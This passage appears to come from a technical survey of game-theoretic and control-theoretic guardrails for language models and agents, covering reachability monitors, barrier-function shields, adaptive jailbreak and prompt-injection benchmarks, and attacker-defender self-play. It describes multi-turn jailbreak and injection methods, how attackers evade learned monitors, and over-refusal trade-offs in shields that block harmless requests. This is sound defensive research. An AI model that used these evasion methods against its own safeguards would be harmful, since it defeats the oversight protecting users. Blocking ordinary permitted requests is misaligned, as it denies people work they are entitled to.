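ReGuard's training also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, because the model learns from many failures that would be unacceptable in the real world. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 for shopping on one graphics processor, whereas the ideal guardrail, which works with three numbers instead of text, took one hour. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack such simulators. A simulator for security work would also have to include everything an attacker might write, which is harder to model than a car.

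Each ReGuard model enforces one fixed specification, so a new kind of rule requires new training. Even the robot filter that Tabbara and colleagues trained to follow written rules transfers only partly to rules it did not see in training.

ReGuard has no formal guarantee. Pandya and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction, which Huriot and colleagues applied to a robot's filter, to add one after training. Such a guarantee would hold under the conditions represented in the calibration data, but an attacker can change those conditions.

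### Later tests of recovery and look-ahead

ReGuard tries to recover before any harm occurs, whereas *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* studies recovery afterward. Its benchmark has 50 tasks in which an agent must repair a harmful state on a computer. The agent generates several recovery plans, and a model trained on human preferences ranks them. Human judges rated the resulting recoveries higher than those of the unmodified agent.

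Other guardrails look ahead without learning a value function. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the short-term and long-term risks of an action before a computer-using agent carries it out. The guardrail needs no training in a simulator, but its effectiveness depends on how well the model predicts.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in November with four recent models on office-style workflows and simulated household tasks. In one setting, the agent could consult the predictions. In another, the guardrail blocked actions with bad predicted outcomes and prompted the agent to revise them.

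On the workflows, blocking raised the safety score of all four models, for example from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Task completion fell for three of the four, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens. Showing the predictions without blocking lowered the safety score of two models. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of confirmed safe successes from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

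Risk forecasts became much less reliable over longer horizons, where a look-ahead guardrail should outperform a one-step monitor. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they corrupted the content of the predictions, so part of the benefit may come just from making the agent reconsider.

These results do not carry over directly to ReGuard, which learns its values from outcomes and does not ask the agent to interpret a forecast. When its monitor flags a problem, the fallback acts in the agent's place. The agent therefore cannot ignore or misread a warning, but the fallback has to be able to do the task itself. Steering a car by choosing among three answers or removing items from a cart is much easier than repairing a half-finished office workflow.

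## Reachability and barrier functions inside a conversation

ReGuard reads text, but its failure margin describes a car or a shopping cart. In a conversation, the text itself can be the failure, such as an insult or instructions for making a weapon. Three teams have applied reachability or barrier functions to this problem. In their methods, the state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text, and nobody can write down exact equations for how these numbers change.

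### Text generation as a trajectory

A language model's internal state changes with each token it writes, so a response traces a path through the space of possible states. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat offensive language as F and use a method called BRT-Align to try to predict whether the path will enter F.

A model stores numbers for every token so far, so its exact state grows with the text. BRT-Align uses a shorter, fixed-length state zₜ, the output of the model's 20th layer for the latest token. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so that each state leads to exactly one next state. This is only approximately true, because zₜ leaves out most of the stored numbers.

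A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets supplies the failure margin. If c is its estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive, the margin is

g(zₜ) = 0.5 − c

The value V(zₜ) is the smallest margin from token t to the end of the response. States with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, which gives BRT-Align its name. It is called a "tube" because entering F at any token counts, not only at the last.

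The prompt fixes the whole response, so V involves no choice by either player, unlike the value function in collision avoidance. When Karnik and Bansal speak of worst-case evolution, they mean the worst moment on a single path.

They had each model complete prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and scored the partial responses with the classifier. They then trained a small network to estimate V using the discounted safety equation, without its maximum over controls and with V equal to g at the last token. The discount factor, γ = 0.99, limits how far ahead the network can warn of harm. For example, if the margin stays at 0.4 and drops to −0.3 at the last token, the discounted value is negative only within 55 tokens of the drop.

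A simpler version of BRT-Align labels every state with the margin of the finished response. If the margin goes from 0.3 to −0.1 and ends at 0.2, this version counts the response as safe, while the tube version counts it as a failure.

### Early warning and steering

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on the BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety datasets. With Llama2-7b, the tube version flagged 98.5% of the responses that ended up offensive and correctly passed 75.0% of the harmless ones. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Some of the tube version's false alarms may come from the scoring, which uses only the margin at the end.

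About a tenth of Llama2-7b's responses across the three datasets were offensive. At that rate, roughly 70% of the tube version's alarms would be false. Stopping the model at every alarm would cut off many harmless answers.

Karnik and Bansal report an average warning of 7–10 tokens before the harmful text. Their table, however, gives the position of the first flagged token, which ranged across the five models from 7.4 to 12.3 for the tube version and from 10.1 to 28.9 for the simpler one. These positions show how early in a response the alarm came, but not how many tokens remained before the harmful text.

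BRT-Align can also steer the model. When V is at or below a threshold, it samples random changes to the state within a fixed radius and applies the one that gives the highest V. The table shows results for the tube version. Coherence is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

| Model | Offensive responses made safe | Best competing method | Safe responses to all prompts, before → after | Coherence for all prompts, before → after |
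|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 33.4% | 92.0% → 96.8% | 0.545 → 0.518 |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 48.4% | 90.1% → 95.9% | 0.617 → 0.605 |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 38.0% | 92.5% → 96.6% | 0.551 → 0.542 |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 29.9% | 96.1% → 97.0% | 0.421 → 0.423 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 40.4% | 98.1% → 98.3% | 0.403 → 0.404 |

The second and fourth columns are hard to reconcile. Without steering, 1.9% of gpt-oss-20b's responses were offensive. Correcting 67.4% of them should leave about 0.6%, but with steering the rate was 1.7%. The other four models show the same kind of gap. Steering may therefore have made some harmless responses offensive, although the two evaluations also differ in the number of training runs.

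The changes to the state can be large. For Qwen2-1.5B, the chosen radius was 100, while the longest state vector had length 80. On the prompts that had produced offensive text, steering lowered this model's coherence to 0.466, compared with 0.564 for both competing methods. A low score is not always bad, since a good answer to an offensive prompt may differ from the prompt. But some steered answers were odd, including one that asked readers how they would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

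The same classifier defined the margin and scored the steered responses, so these figures measure how well steering avoids text that the classifier labels offensive. Politely worded instructions for a crime could have a positive margin throughout. Karnik and Bansal say they have not covered misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks, and they leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

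### How a barrier function limits each step

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves. The safety region has this property as long as the defender plays a winning strategy. A *barrier function* b is a way to prove it. The function is zero or more on a set of states outside F and negative elsewhere, and from every state in the set the defender must have a control that satisfies

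b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(current state)

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. If b starts at zero or more, it can then never become negative. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast b may fall: its rate of change must be at least −α · b.

For example, suppose a cart is on a track that ends at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall, and each second the defender chooses how far to move it. With b = d and α = 0.2, the cart may move toward the wall by at most a fifth of the remaining distance each second. If it starts 10 m away and always moves the maximum, it moves 2 m, then 1.6 m, then 1.28 m, and keeps getting closer to the wall without ever hitting it.

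Suppose an attacker can also push the cart up to 0.5 m towards the wall each second. The condition must hold against the full push, so the defender may move the cart at most 0.2d − 0.5 m towards the wall each second. This limit is 1.5 m when the cart is 10 m from the wall and zero at 2.5 m. Closer than that, the defender must reverse the cart, and at the wall it must be able to reverse by 0.5 m each second. If the cart cannot reverse, the attacker can eventually push it into the wall from any distance, so no barrier function exists.

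A shield based on a value function can leave the agent alone until it reaches the boundary of the safe set, whereas one based on a barrier function slows it down gradually, as the robot filter of Oh, Nguyen and colleagues did. A barrier function may also describe a smaller safe set than the value function does. A smaller set can be easier to find, but the shield then refuses more actions than necessary.

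### The user as opponent at every turn

A *jailbreak* is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the harmful request over several messages that may each look harmless. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) treats such a conversation as a system that the user tries to drive into F, and calls its shield a *neural barrier function* (NBF).

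An existing language tool turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. If wₖ is the embedding of the user's k-th query, the state of the conversation changes as

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, wₖ)

where f is a neural network and x₀ is zero. A second network predicts the embedding of the model's response from xₖ and wₖ. Training adjusts both networks until these predictions match recorded responses. The state then summarises whatever in the history helps to predict the response. It depends only on the user's queries, however, so if two models receive the same queries and answer differently, the shield assigns them the same state.

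GPT-4o scored every recorded response from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning unsafe. A third network learned to predict the score from the state and the next query. From its output, Hu and colleagues compute a danger score:

h(x, w) = probability of score 5 − highest probability of any other score

For example, if score 5 has probability 0.30 and the other four have 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, then h is 0.05. The shield treats the query as dangerous, although the network gives a 70% chance of a safe response.

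The user is the attacker and may send any query that reasonably follows from the conversation. With the sign reversed so that positive values are safe, the barrier function is

b(x) = −( max over possible queries w of h(x, w) + η )

The threshold η sets how cautious the shield is. A positive b(x) means that, according to the predictor, no possible next query would produce a harmful response. The paper's theorem requires b to be positive in the current state and in every state the next query could lead to. If this holds at every turn, the conversation stays safe.

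Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible queries, so Hu and colleagues assume that the queries in recorded attacks are the most harmful ones available. To collect them, they ran four attack methods against GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,254 of the 5,327 resulting conversations ended in a jailbreak. They also add a training term that penalises positive danger scores except near the end of an attack, because they assume that earlier turns are still safe.

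At run time, the shield checks only the latest query and blocks it if h(xₖ₋₁, wₖ) + η is zero or more. The defender can refuse the user's query, unlike the bank's clearing in the payment game. If h were exact, this check would keep every response safe without looking further ahead. The protection therefore depends on how accurate h is for the queries attackers send.

### Two tests of the same filter

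Hu and colleagues tested the shield on 200 harmful requests with at most eight turns each. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) later used the released version as a baseline for its own defence, with 120 harmful requests and seven attack methods. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. In these tests, Hu and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B, while Miah and colleagues protected Llama-3.1-8B and set η to 0.

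| Attack | Hu and colleagues: no shield | η = 0 | η = 0.001 | Miah and colleagues: no shield | η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Opposite-day | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% | – | – |
| ICON | – | – | – | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | – | – | – | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | – | – | – | 80.8% | 74.2% |
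| Chain-of-Attacks | – | – | – | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| X-Teaming | – | – | – | 90.8% | 85.8% |

Averaged over the seven attacks, Miah and colleagues found that the shield lowered the success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. The two tests largely agree where they overlap, although this average looks much worse than the original results. At η = 0, the shield lowered Crescendo's success rate by a relative 20% in the first test and 19% in the second, and ActorAttack's by 72% and 83%.

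Much of the difference comes from the threshold. The best results in the original paper use η = 0.001, which sharply lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B scored 66.0% without the shield, 64.5% at η = 0 and 46.7% at η = 0.001. Accuracy drops because a blocked question counts as wrong. A change of a thousandth has such a large effect because many ordinary questions have danger scores just below zero. The training penalty may contribute, since it stops applying as soon as a score is no longer positive.

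The shield reduced performance less on other measures. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 7.96 to 7.42 out of 10 at η = 0.001. Hu and colleagues also tested the shield on newer models, where it cut Crescendo's success rate from 35.0% to 15.0% against GPT-5 but only from 37.0% to 30.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also raised GPT-5's refusal rate for harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark from 5.2% to 12.2%.

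The results also depend on the choice of attacks. The released shield was trained on four attack methods, and five of the seven methods in the second test were new to it. It stopped most ICON attacks but few from X-Teaming, Chain-of-Attacks or Foot-in-the-Door. Hu and colleagues had reported that a shield trained without ActorAttack data still cut that attack's success rate from 42.5% to 6.5%. Both results are consistent with a shield that recognises new attacks when they resemble its training data. Miah and colleagues also describe a generalisation gap.

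The attacks in the second test were sometimes stronger too. Crescendo succeeded against the unprotected model in 74.2% of cases, compared with 45.0% in the first test, although the models, requests and judges also differed. Miah and colleagues had an interest in showing their own defence was better, and they did not test the stricter threshold. In their defence, the model assesses the whole conversation in writing before each answer, and 14.5% of attacks succeeded against it.

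Hu and colleagues also tried an attacker with access to the danger score. It generated three variants of each query and sent the one with the highest score. Against GPT-3.5-turbo with the shield at η = 0, this raised the success of Crescendo only from 43.0% to 43.5%. The highest score is the worst case in the theorem, but an attacker trying to evade the shield would look for a harmful query with a low score. The test therefore provides little evidence about evasion. (The next section covers attackers that learn from a defence's responses.)

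*One Turn Too Late* (2026) presents a later defence that checks the model's proposed response before delivery, whereas the NBF has to predict the response from the query. The defence looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the response would give the user enough information to act harmfully.

### BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier condition to a model's internal states while it writes. The method, BarrierSteer, learns several barrier functions from labelled responses. A safe state must satisfy all of them, and an unsafe state must violate at least one. Every token of an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, including tokens that come before the harmful part.

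BarrierSteer first combines the functions into one, B, which is a smooth approximation of their minimum and never exceeds it. It then compares the movement v of the internal state from one token to the next with the barrier condition. If v violates the condition, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

corrected movement = v + λ · ∇B, where λ = −(∇B · v + αB) / |∇B|²

In the cart example without an attacker, an agent that wants to move 3 m from a distance of 10 m would move 2 m instead. BarrierSteer computes its correction with a formula, so it takes only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. SaP, an earlier method that searches for a correction step by step, takes 191 milliseconds.

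Tran and colleagues tested four models with nine attack methods and then with an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the protected model. The training data came from the same nine methods applied to different harmful requests, and did not include the adaptive attack.

| Model | Nine attacks: before → after | Adaptive attack: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% |
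| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% |

BarrierSteer almost eliminates the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still often succeeds against three of the four models. General knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. A larger α strengthens the correction. At α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2-1.5B in 2.7% of cases, but the model refused 76.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

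Combining separately trained barriers can reduce harmful responses more than using one alone. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, each on one category of harm. Together, the barriers lowered the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for single barriers.

Under their theorem, the correction keeps a safe state in the set where B is zero or more and moves an unsafe state towards it. The return can be slow. At α = 0.01, the setting in the table, the theorem guarantees only that a violation shrinks by 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens. The theorem also assumes that the correction directly controls the next movement of the internal state. The language model actually computes a new state for each token, and Tran and colleagues use the difference between successive states only as a local approximation.

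### When everything in the proof is learned

In the braking example, the proof that the car stops in time follows from the known equations of motion and position of the obstacle. In the NBF, neural networks supply the dynamics, the failure set and the barrier. The theorem is still valid, but it guarantees that the conversation is safe only if the networks represent it correctly.

In the experiments, the predictors are sometimes wrong. Every query that passes the shield has a negative danger score, which the proof equates with a safe response, so a successful attack means the predictor was wrong. With η = 0, 36% of Hu and colleagues' Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. BRT-Align makes the opposite error. Karnik and Bansal describe a harmful response as inevitable once V is zero or less, but their monitor flagged a quarter of Llama2-7b's harmless responses.

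As with the latent safety filters for robots, any assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the networks. Gu and Zhu's proof about the release agent also depends on assumptions about the real system, but an engineer can inspect their net for a missing transition, which nobody can do for a network with thousands of inputs. Baheri and Wei allow for sampling error by widening their probability estimates, but none of the three methods here bounds the error of its networks. Even a small error rate would matter against an attacker who can keep trying.

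Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property, and it applies to internal states, not the generated text. The mathematics still helps decide when and how strongly to intervene. In the BarrierSteer experiments, interventions chosen this way defended better than pushing every state in a fixed direction. But the evidence that the defences work comes from the attack tests, not the theorems.

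### From conversations to tool calls

None of these experiments involved an agent with tools, and several differences make it doubtful that the results would carry over. First, the failure set would differ, because a politely worded tool call can still cause harm. The margin would therefore have to measure outcomes, as ReGuard's does.

The NBF checks what the user types, whereas a prompt injection arrives in a web page or a tool result. A designer could run the same check on tool results, but a single embedding would then have to represent a whole page, and the injected line may have little effect on it. Blocking the page could also deprive the agent of information it needs.

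The fall in Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score suggests that steering can damage work that must be exact. A slightly altered sentence may still be a good answer, but one altered digit in an account number can send a payment to the wrong account. BRT-Align and BarrierSteer also need access to the model's internal states, which companies that use another developer's model usually lack, while the NBF needs only the text.

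Early warning is also less valuable for tool calls than for chat. A chatbot's user may read each token as it appears, so a monitor has to act before the harmful words appear. A tool call has no effect until the agent finishes writing it and the system executes it, so a shield can wait for the complete call and check its exact arguments.

A monitor of internal states could still supplement such a shield. For example, after the monitor raises an alarm, the shield could require human approval before the agent's next payment. The shield would enforce this rule exactly, but an attacker who evaded the monitor would never trigger the requirement.

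## Attackers that adapt: prompt injection and jailbreaking as trained games

An attacker who fails against a defence can study the reply and try again. A safety game does not need to model this learning, because a defender in the winning region can beat every sequence of moves. But nobody can list all the possible moves when they are free text. Hu and colleagues therefore trained their barrier function for conversations on recorded attacks, which do not adapt when the shield changes. Other teams train an attacker together with the defender, or have a program search for attacks. Such an attacker has limited powers, and the teams aim for an equilibrium between the two players instead of a winning region.

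### Fifteen attempts instead of one

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains by reacting to the defender's answers. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios. In one, an assistant drafts replies to support tickets and must never include a certain referral code. One language model, the attacker, writes the hostile input, and another, the defender, does the task. If an attack fails, the attacker sees the defender's answer and may try again, up to 15 rounds in all. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

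Three models played both roles in every pairing, for a total of 945 battles.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with a single attempt would have made all three models look almost immune. The success rates were still rising at round 15. (In their conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

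More attempts would help even an attacker that learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues separated the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but could not see this history won none of 36. Memory also helped the defender. In another comparison, a defender that remembered the earlier rounds lost 31.5% of battles, while one that started afresh each time lost 57.4%.

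They also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The replayed attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against the original target model, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A fixed collection of attacks can therefore understate the risk to a new model, even if every attack in it once worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly warns that robust defences look easier to build than they are when evaluators use only fixed attackers or ones with little computing power.

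The scenarios involved no working tools, so an attack counted as a success if the output contained forbidden text or a forbidden decision. The same attack on an agent with tools might do more harm, or a shield might block the resulting tool call.

### Equilibrium in place of a winning region

In a game where each player receives a score at the end, a pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can raise their expected score by changing only their own strategy. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An attacker who could lower the defender's expected score below its equilibrium value would therefore raise their own by switching strategies, which the definition rules out. So a defender who plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium score, in expectation, against every attacker.

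This protection disappears when the attacker's and defender's scores are not exact opposites. The attacker in the game may have no reason to switch strategy, but an attacker with other aims could do the defender more harm by switching.

A defender in a winning region wins every run, whereas an equilibrium strategy guarantees only an average result over many runs, and the defender may lose some of them.

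### CoER: injection as a game with hidden moves

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that read hostile tool results. It models each task as a turn-based Markov game with partial observation and a finite horizon, meaning that each run ends after a limited number of steps. Neither player sees the full state, which includes the condition of the tools, both players' histories, the injection sites already used, whose turn it is and how many steps remain.

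The defender writes messages and calls tools. The attacker can write only at *injection sites*, which are marked places inside tool results. When a tool call returns a result containing a site, the run pauses, the attacker inserts text and the run continues. Each site can be used only once, so the attacker can act again only if the defender reaches another site.

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
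| Sees | its instructions, the conversation and the tool results, including injected text | the attack goal, the defender's visible messages and calls, the text around the site, and its own earlier attempts |
| Does not see | the attacker's history | the defender's private instructions and reasoning, and sites not yet reached |
| Reward | 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for safely failing to complete it, −1 if the attack succeeds | 1 if the attack succeeds, 0.05 for a failed attack in the correct format, otherwise 0 |

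Ordinary programs check the tool calls and final states to decide whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed the task. Both can happen in one run, for example when an agent buys what the user wanted but also leaks a one-time password. The defender's reward for such a run is −1. Suppose F is the set of states in which the attack has succeeded and T is the set in which the task is complete. The defender then gets a positive reward only for runs that reach T and never enter F.

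The average reward nevertheless allows a trade that a reach-avoid game would not. Zhang and colleagues show that

expected defender reward = 1.2 · (share of safe completions) − 0.8 · (share of successful attacks) − 0.2

Suppose a change in the defender turns three safe but unfinished runs into safe completions and four other runs into successful attacks. The completions add 3.6 to the total reward and the attacks subtract 3.2, so training would favour the change.

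The game is also *general-sum*, since the attacker's reward is not the negative of the defender's. The attacker earns nothing extra for keeping the defender from finishing its task, so it has no incentive to learn attacks that only obstruct. An equilibrium of this game would give no assurance against an attacker whose goal is obstruction.

### How the two players train each other

Both players start from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Training has three stages:

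1. The attacker imitates 3,995 successful attack conversations that two other models produced against the untrained defender. This gives it a wider range of attacks to start from. Against the untrained defender, its success rate in the runs where it could act rose from 38.8% to 49.6%, and the second stage raised it to 65.7%.
2. Both players learn by reinforcement. In 40% of the attacked runs their current versions meet. In 25% the current defender faces an earlier attacker, in 25% the current attacker faces an earlier defender, and in 10% the defender faces a fixed attack template.
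3. Saved attackers from the second stage attack two stronger models. The defender then imitates 5,760 runs in which these models completed the task safely.

The earlier opponents are there to prevent forgetting. A defender trained only against the newest attacker could lose its resistance to an old trick, and the attacker could then use it again. Training against varied opponents also helps the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a much larger training run of this kind and reports that attackers trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against many defenders learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

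Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of the defender on 1,187 combinations of a task and an adaptive attack, three times each. They used a separate set of 157 tasks to measure completion without an attack.

| Defender | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed templates | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
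| Trained with the attacker, current versions only | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained with current and earlier attackers | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| All three stages (CoER) | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

After the game, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and the imitation stage then brought the success rate close to zero. The game also contributed to that stage in two ways. When the untrained model imitated demonstrations made under fixed attacks, 15.0% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 6.0% when the demonstrations were made under the trained attackers, and to 0.25% when the defender had also been through the second stage.

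Part of the skill comes from the stronger models. One of them, GLM-5.2, let through only 0.4% of the same attacks without this training. Designers who can afford to run such a model may gain little from the procedure.

### How low the attack rate stays

To test for an equilibrium, one would fix the defender and look for the best possible attacker. Zhang and colleagues did a limited version of this by freezing the finished defender and continuing to train the attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59% of the runs in which it could act. This is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve, whereas Baheri and Wei's certificate gives an upper limit for every agent behind their shield.

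When four saved attackers each made two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases, compared with 0.25% for a single attempt by the standard attacker. The eight attempts per case must therefore have had an average success rate of at least 0.62%, more than twice the standard attacker's.

On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, a different kind of attacker did better still. GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive injections, which succeeded in 37.4% of cases against the untrained model, 15.8% against the defender from the second stage and 14.1% against the finished defender. The imitation stage, which had almost eliminated attacks in the main test, made little difference here. The tasks also differ, so the change of attacker may not fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and defender share a base model and that other attackers could expose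 weaknesses theirs misses.

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train its model GPT-5.6. In an exercise with held-out scenarios, GPT-Red could query its target before submitting an attack, and fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. Wallace and colleagues think real attackers would succeed less often, because the exercise left out the other protections around the deployed model. They also write that robustness is far from solved.

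### A guarantee at equilibrium

None of these measurements proves that a defender is safe. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem for jailbreaks in conversation, first published in June 2025. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the same model rewrites a given request as the attacker, then answers the result as the defender. A separate *reward model* scores each pair of prompt and response.

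In the theorem's idealised game, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe response scores between 0 and 1 depending on its quality, and a refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. The theorem says that a defender at Nash equilibrium has an expected score of at least zero on every prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

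1. Suppose the equilibrium defender's expected score on some prompt is negative, say −0.1.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −0.1 or lower.
3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so the two strategies were not at equilibrium.

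The result covers even prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because the attacker could always switch to them.

An equilibrium does not ensure that the defender is useful. If the attacker sends only prompts for which refusal is the best answer, a defender that refuses everything is at equilibrium, just as the invoice agent wins a safety game by waiting forever. Liu and colleagues therefore mix harmless requests into the training and penalise the defender for refusing them.

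This penalty has to be small enough for the theorem to apply. In training, avoiding a harmful response adds h to the defender's score, and giving one subtracts h. Choosing correctly between refusing and answering adds q, and choosing wrongly subtracts q. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore scores h − q, while a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge misclassifies as harmless scores q − h. The theorem requires the refusal to score at least zero and the harmful answer to score below zero, so h must be greater than q. If they were equal, an attacker who disguised a request well enough could obtain a harmful answer without any penalty to the defender.

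### Averages and single answers

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) objects that a non-negative average can hide unsafe responses. Suppose a defender's response to a prompt scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and is otherwise unsafe, scoring −1. The expected score is 0.35, which satisfies the theorem, but anyone who sends the prompt repeatedly will soon get the unsafe response.

The gap concerns prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. In equilibrium, the defender never gives the worse answer to a prompt that the attacker does send, because that would lower its score. A few bad answers on the other prompts don't lower its score, as long as the average stays high enough that the attacker does not switch to those prompts. A real attacker can still send them and sometimes get a bad answer.

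Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter condition, *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose. They prove that if every prompt has some refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least zero, then in such an equilibrium every response the defender gives with positive probability also scores at least zero.

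To prove this, let M be the highest score that any response to a given prompt can earn. M is at least zero because the fallback is available. If the defender sometimes gave a response scoring less than M, it could raise its average by giving one that scores M instead. It therefore gives only responses that score M. In the example, it would always choose the answer worth 0.5.

This argument, which does not involve the attacker, shows that a defender that always chooses the highest-scoring response is safe by that score whenever a safe response exists. In a safety game, this means every prompt lies in the winning region, because the defender can always refuse. The hard part is training a language model to play the winning strategy on prompts it has never seen.

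### What the trained models achieve

Neither paper claims that training reaches an exact equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say their theorem describes a property of an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training converges to one. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models. They approximate it by using separate models for the attacker and the defender and training each in turn while the other stays fixed.

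Both methods made models safer, but neither reduced the attack success rate to zero. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, and X-Teaming is an adaptive attack over several turns.

| Method and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| MAGIC, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 19.8% |
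| Self-RedTeam, X-Teaming | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| MAGIC, X-Teaming | 94.9% | 85.4% |

MAGIC used the same judge model, Qwen3Guard, to give rewards in training and to score the WildJailbreak test. A defender at the theorem's equilibrium would have had a rate of zero by that judge, so the trained defender was not at that equilibrium. The contest levelled off during training, which Wen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the game had reached an equilibrium. It could equally mean that their attacker had stopped finding new attacks, and the X-Teaming result shows that many remained.

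Both theorems define "safe" as safe according to the reward model, so even a perfect defender may give a harmful answer of a kind that the reward model fails to detect. The first column suggests that results depend heavily on the judge. The same untrained model had a success rate of 86.4% on WildJailbreak in one paper and 70.1% in the other, probably in large part because the first paper used a different judge, WildGuard.

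Liu and colleagues checked whether their model had only learned to score well with the judge used in training. They trained a model with Qwen3Guard's rewards and scored it with WildGuard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than a model trained with WildGuard. Attack tests with unrelated judges also showed improvement. The gains therefore seem real, but these checks do not show that any judge is right about every answer, which the theorems would require. The programs that check tool calls in CoER are less prone to this problem, although they recognise only the attack goals that someone has specified.

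### Searching the space of prompts

A defence can also search for attacks while it runs, without changing the model. Han and Zhu (2025) do this with a method from robotics in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. They model a conversation as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. The defender leads by accepting, refusing or redirecting a request, and the attacker follows with the next prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and both get 0 otherwise.

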